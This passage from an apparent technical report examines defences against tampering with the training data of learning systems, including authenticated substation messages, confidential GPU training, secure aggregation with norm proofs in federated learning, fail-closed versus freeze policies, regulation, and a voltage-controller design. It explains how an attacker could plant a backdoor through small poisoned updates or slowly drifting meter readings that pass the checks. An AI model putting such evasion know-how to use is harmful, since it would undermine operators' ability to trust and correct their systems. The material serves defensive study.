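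To save time, Hussain and colleagues compute the tag only over the message counter and the readings, which change with every message. The receiver compares the other fields, including the sensor's name, with stored values. Each stream therefore needs its own key, because if two sensors shared a key, an attacker could put one sensor's name on the other's readings and the tag would still match.

Herath, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security*, tested a check on GOOSE messages that combines authentication tags with rules about message order. Verifying the tag took 0.38 milliseconds on average, and adding the rules brought the total to 0.54, with a maximum of 0.88. Tags alone let a replayed message through, and the rules alone accepted a forged message with the next sequence number. Together they stopped both attacks and still met the 3-millisecond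 limit.

Later training on these readings doesn't have the same deadline. The sensor could tag each reading for immediate use and also sign one Merkle root covering a full second of readings. At the laptop's speed, the signature would take 4.3 milliseconds for 4,000 readings, or about 1 microsecond each, plus the time for hashing. The relay would act on the tag, and the training program would check the signature before using the data. Another device with the shared key could still briefly deceive the relay, but it couldn't add false readings to the training set.

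### The slowdown from encrypted training

Confidential computing for graphics processors (GPUs) extends a trusted execution environment to the GPU and encrypts the data that leaves it. How much this slows training depends mostly on how much the GPUs communicate. In data-parallel training, each GPU works on different examples, and then the GPUs add up their corrections so that every copy of the model receives the same update.

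A common method passes pieces of the corrections around a ring. With $n$ GPUs, each exchange takes $n-1$ steps to add the pieces and another $n-1$ to distribute the totals. At every step, each GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. If one update needs $k$ exchanges, each GPU performs

$$4k(n-1)$$

encryptions and decryptions, each with a tag to make or check. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, counted 5 exchanges for a small image model and 142 for GPT-2 XL, a language model. On four GPUs that makes 60 operations for the image model and 1,704 for GPT-2 XL.

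Lee and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 8.68 times for protected training on four GPUs, and 41.6 times for GPT-2 XL. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2 XL slowdown to 3.03 times. NVIDIA had not yet released the drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so they wrote their own encryption software to imitate it. Their results are therefore more useful for understanding what causes the slowdown than for predicting its size on current hardware.

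NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs can encrypt the links between them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models on one machine with eight of these GPUs, with protection on and off:

| Model | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
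| 41 billion weights, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, only some active at a time | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A 13% slowdown would add about eight days to a 60-day training run. The slowdown came entirely from encrypted traffic between GPUs, and the calculations inside each GPU were as fast as before.

The tests were independent of NVIDIA, but Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from reports of a small slowdown. They didn't test whether the protection withstands an attack, or measure training across several machines, which large models need. Confidential mode blocks the direct path between a GPU's memory and the network card, so data has to go through the CPUs at both ends. This could make the slowdown for a large cluster much higher than 13%.

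Protection also slows reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating answers for the grader to score. Asad and Grunseid found that protection slowed generation by 34 to 39% on a single GPU with standard software. Each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, and the GPU had to wait while the machine copied out each new piece of text. Bundling the commands and copying in the background reduced the slowdown to under 1%.

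### Secrecy against inspection

Confidential mode also disables the tools that show engineers in detail what a GPU is doing, because their readings could leak protected data. Similarly, when substations encrypt messages sent over public networks, security monitors can't read them. Nozomi Networks' *Decrypt R-GOOSE Messages in Power Substations at Scale per IEC 62351-9* proposes giving the monitor the keys. With a shared key, however, anyone who took over the monitor could forge messages as well as read them.

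The conflict is sharpest in federated learning. Suppose several hospitals train a model together by sending updates to a central server instead of sharing patient records. An update can reveal information about the patients whose records produced it, so the hospitals may use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the sum of the updates.

Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. If hospital $i$ has update $x_i$ and shares the number $s_{ij}$ with hospital $j$, it sends

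$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j>i} s_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} s_{ji} \pmod M$$

where $M$ is a large number at which the arithmetic wraps around, like a clock. With three hospitals and one weight, and ignoring the wrapping, it could look like this:

| Hospital | Update | Secret numbers | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +50 +20 | 72 |
| B | 3 | −50 +70 | 23 |
| C | −1 | −20 −70 | −91 |
| Sum | 4 | 0 | 4 |

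Suppose an attacker at hospital C replaces the hospital's update of −1 with 100. The server receives 72, 23 and 10, which add up to 105. It may detect that the total is unusually large, but it can't identify which hospital caused this. Without secure aggregation, it would have received 100 alongside 2 and 3 and could have rejected the 100.

#### Proving that an update is small

The server can require each hospital to prove, without revealing its update, that the update is within a size limit. The usual measure of size is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. The hospital publishes a commitment, a value that hides the update but prevents the hospital from changing it later. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the update's norm is within the limit and that the masked numbers it sent contain the same update.

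The proof also has to show that each number is small, because the arithmetic wraps around at $M$. If $M$ were 97, an update of 14 would have a square of 196, which wraps around to 2, so the update would pass a check that its square is at most 4.

These proofs are practical for small updates. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reported that each participant had to compute for up to 80 seconds for an update of 250,000 16-bit numbers. If the time grew in proportion, an update to a billion weights would take up to about 89 hours per round. Hospitals could avoid most of this computation by using LoRA, which trains far fewer numbers.

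A norm check stops an attacker from taking over the model in one round. With 100 hospitals and a norm limit of 1, a single hospital can shift the average by at most 0.01 per round. But over 100 rounds the total shift could reach 1 if the honest updates don't counteract it, and they may barely counteract a backdoor. An attacker who controlled ten hospitals could reach the same total in ten rounds.

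The proof also doesn't show that a hospital trained on correct labels. A hospital that mislabels one rare disease can still produce an update of normal size. An honest children's hospital may exceed the limit because its patients differ from those at other hospitals, and lowering the limit to slow an attacker would exclude more hospitals like it.

The hospitals could instead give up a little secrecy. The server could add up the updates in ten groups of ten, compare the sums, and reject any that looks wrong. This reveals more about each hospital, and rejecting a group discards up to nine honest updates. The server could also inspect individual updates inside a trusted execution environment, but the hospitals would then have to trust the hardware and the inspection program.

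### Stopping against continuing

A gate that fails closed, rejecting whatever it can't verify, protects the weights, but the same policy can be dangerous for a machine in operation. If a relay discards a genuine command to open a circuit breaker because it can't verify it, an electrical fault may damage equipment. But obeying unverified commands would let an attacker cut off the power.

Herath and colleagues showed how an attacker can exploit a check that fails closed. They flooded a receiver with 1,000 false messages a second. A check that used only rules about message order discarded these at first, but then lost track of the sequence and began discarding genuine messages too. Verifying each message's tag first prevented this, because the false messages were rejected before the rules were applied. When the attacker instead blocked genuine messages, the rules triggered an alarm, but no check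 could supply the missing commands.

Operators face the same choice when they replace keys. *Group Domain of Interpretation (GDOI) Protocol Support for IEC 62351 Security Services* (Weis, Seewald and Falk, 2017) describes a protocol that lets a sender check what percentage of receivers have a new key before switching to it. If 95 of 100 devices have the key, switching cuts off the other five, while waiting leaves all 100 relying on an old key that someone may have stolen. The protocol also lets operators issue keys that never expire, which avoids the interruption but puts no time limit on a thief's use of a stolen key.

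Commercial pressure probably favours keeping systems running. Banerjee and Aarne point out that outages directly reduce revenue, so companies already have a strong reason to prevent them, whereas integrity receives too little attention.

A controller that learns in operation has another option, because it can stop learning without stopping work:

| Response to a failed check | Control | Learning | Main danger |
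|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Stops | Stops | The machine is unavailable when people need it |
| Fail open | Continues | Continues | Unchecked data changes the controller |
| Freeze | Continues with the last approved model | Stops | The model goes out of date |

The controller should return to the last approved model rather than freeze the latest one, which may already contain tampered updates. It should also stop trying random actions, since it no longer learns from them. It can keep storing new data in quarantine, so that learning can resume once someone has checked the data.

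A freeze needs a time limit. If wear in a pump changed its best setting by 0.1% a day and the plant could tolerate an error of 5%, a frozen model would be usable for about 50 days. Replacing the pump could make the model wrong immediately.

Freezing the model doesn't help if the controller's live readings are false, because even an untampered model will respond to them. The machine then needs a simpler fallback that doesn't depend on those readings, such as holding a safe setting or handing control to a person.

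Freezing helps Bellman Deviation Detection, which looks for feedback inconsistent with an agent's own value estimates, by preventing those estimates from adapting to false rewards. But an eavesdropper can keep learning while the agent is frozen, until the guarantee in Rani and Franceschetti no longer holds. In the earlier example, the attacker's value drift was 3 and the guarantee required more than 1.9. The drift shrinks roughly inversely with the square root of the observation time, so if the attacker had needed ten days of eavesdropping to reach 3, about 15 more would bring it below 1.9.

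### Learning in the field against approved updates

Regulators normally approve a particular version of a product, but a system that keeps learning changes after approval. In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has let the maker ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make the planned changes without a new application.

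FDA guidance divides the plan into three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining an alarm for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) on data from new hospitals.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers data collection, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will control the risks.

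If a retrained alarm misses more cases than the plan allows, the maker can't release it under the plan. The guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically, which have to meet the same conditions. A device that changed its weights after every patient would have to run the promised tests each time, so making approved updates in batches is much more practical.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach for high-risk systems. If the provider specified a change in advance and the original assessment covered it, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification that needs a new assessment.

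Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it does not itself require the logs to be tamper-evident. Another article sets a minimum retention period of six months, which may be too short for investigating tampering. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the developer discovers the backdoor nine months after release, when the earliest logs might already have been deleted.

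Article 15 requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that poison training data or pre-trained components. A provider that only detected poisoning would therefore struggle to show that it had complied, although "where appropriate" is open to interpretation.

The same article requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Such loops can corrupt training without an attacker. Suppose the sepsis alarm correctly warns a doctor, who treats the patient early enough to prevent sepsis. If the training program labels the warning as a false alarm, the model learns not to raise the alarm in similar cases, and signatures and hashes would not reveal the problem.

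These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. The first group includes safety components in the electricity supply, and the second includes many medical devices.

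In December 2025, CISA and agencies from several other countries published voluntary guidance for industrial systems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance advises operators to keep people responsible for safety, test AI systems before relying on them, and provide failsafes so that a fault in the AI doesn't disrupt critical operations. Freezing the model would satisfy the failsafe recommendation only if the plant could run without the model.

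### A design for a voltage controller

A hypothetical controller learns to keep the voltage steady in part of a power grid. Once a minute, it decides whether to adjust a transformer. Its reward is zero when the voltage is exactly right and no adjustment is necessary, and negative otherwise. Relays with fixed rules handle faults, so the controller never has to meet the 3-millisecond deadline. A separate program rejects any adjustment outside a safe range.

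The copy in the substation doesn't learn. It sends its data to a training machine, which produces a new version each month. The operator can therefore treat the same information differently depending on its use:

| Interface | When the controller acts | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage readings | Gated: tag and message order | Gated: signature and comparison with a second meter |
| Weather forecasts | Monitored: nobody knows yet whether they are right | Gated: comparison with the weather that followed |
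| Engineers' overrides | Monitored: an emergency can't wait for a second approval | Gated: another engineer confirms the reason |
| Rewards | Not used | Gated: the program recalculates them from signed readings |
| Code, settings and model versions | Gated: signature checked before loading | Gated: two people approve each change |

At first, the operator lets forecasts and overrides through and only monitors them, because delaying them could do more harm than accepting a false one, and the safe range limits the damage a false one can do. By the end of the month, the operator has had time to check them, and only those that pass can change the model.

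If someone changes a stored reward from −0.1 to +0.1, the range check rejects it, because this controller never earns a positive reward. A change to −0.01 would be within range, but the recalculation would reveal it. At one reward a minute, a 30-day month produces 43,200 rewards, few enough to recalculate them all. With one signed file of readings per hour, the signature checks would take a few seconds a month, even if each one took the 4.3 milliseconds that the laptop needed to make a signature.

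The operator owns every substation and trains on its own machines. It can inspect all the data directly, so it doesn't need secure aggregation, and it may decide that confidential computing isn't worth the slowdown.

Before releasing a new version, the operator tests it in a simulated grid and on recordings of past faults. If a check fails or can't be completed, the substation keeps the previous version. A fixed rule takes over after 90 days without an approved update, or immediately, using the second meter, if the main voltage readings fail their checks.

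The monthly schedule gives investigators time. A false record from the first day of the month can't affect the substation for about 30 days, whereas a learner that updated itself every minute could use it almost immediately. But the monthly schedule also makes the controller slow to adapt. If a large solar farm joins the grid on the second day, the model may perform poorly for weeks unless the operator trains and tests an extra version.

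An attacker who controlled both voltage meters could still shift their readings slowly and by the same amount. The signatures would be valid, the meters would agree, and the recalculated rewards would match. The operator might not discover the shift until an engineer tested the meters against a portable instrument. The operator would then have to discard all readings taken since the previous test and withdraw every model trained on them.
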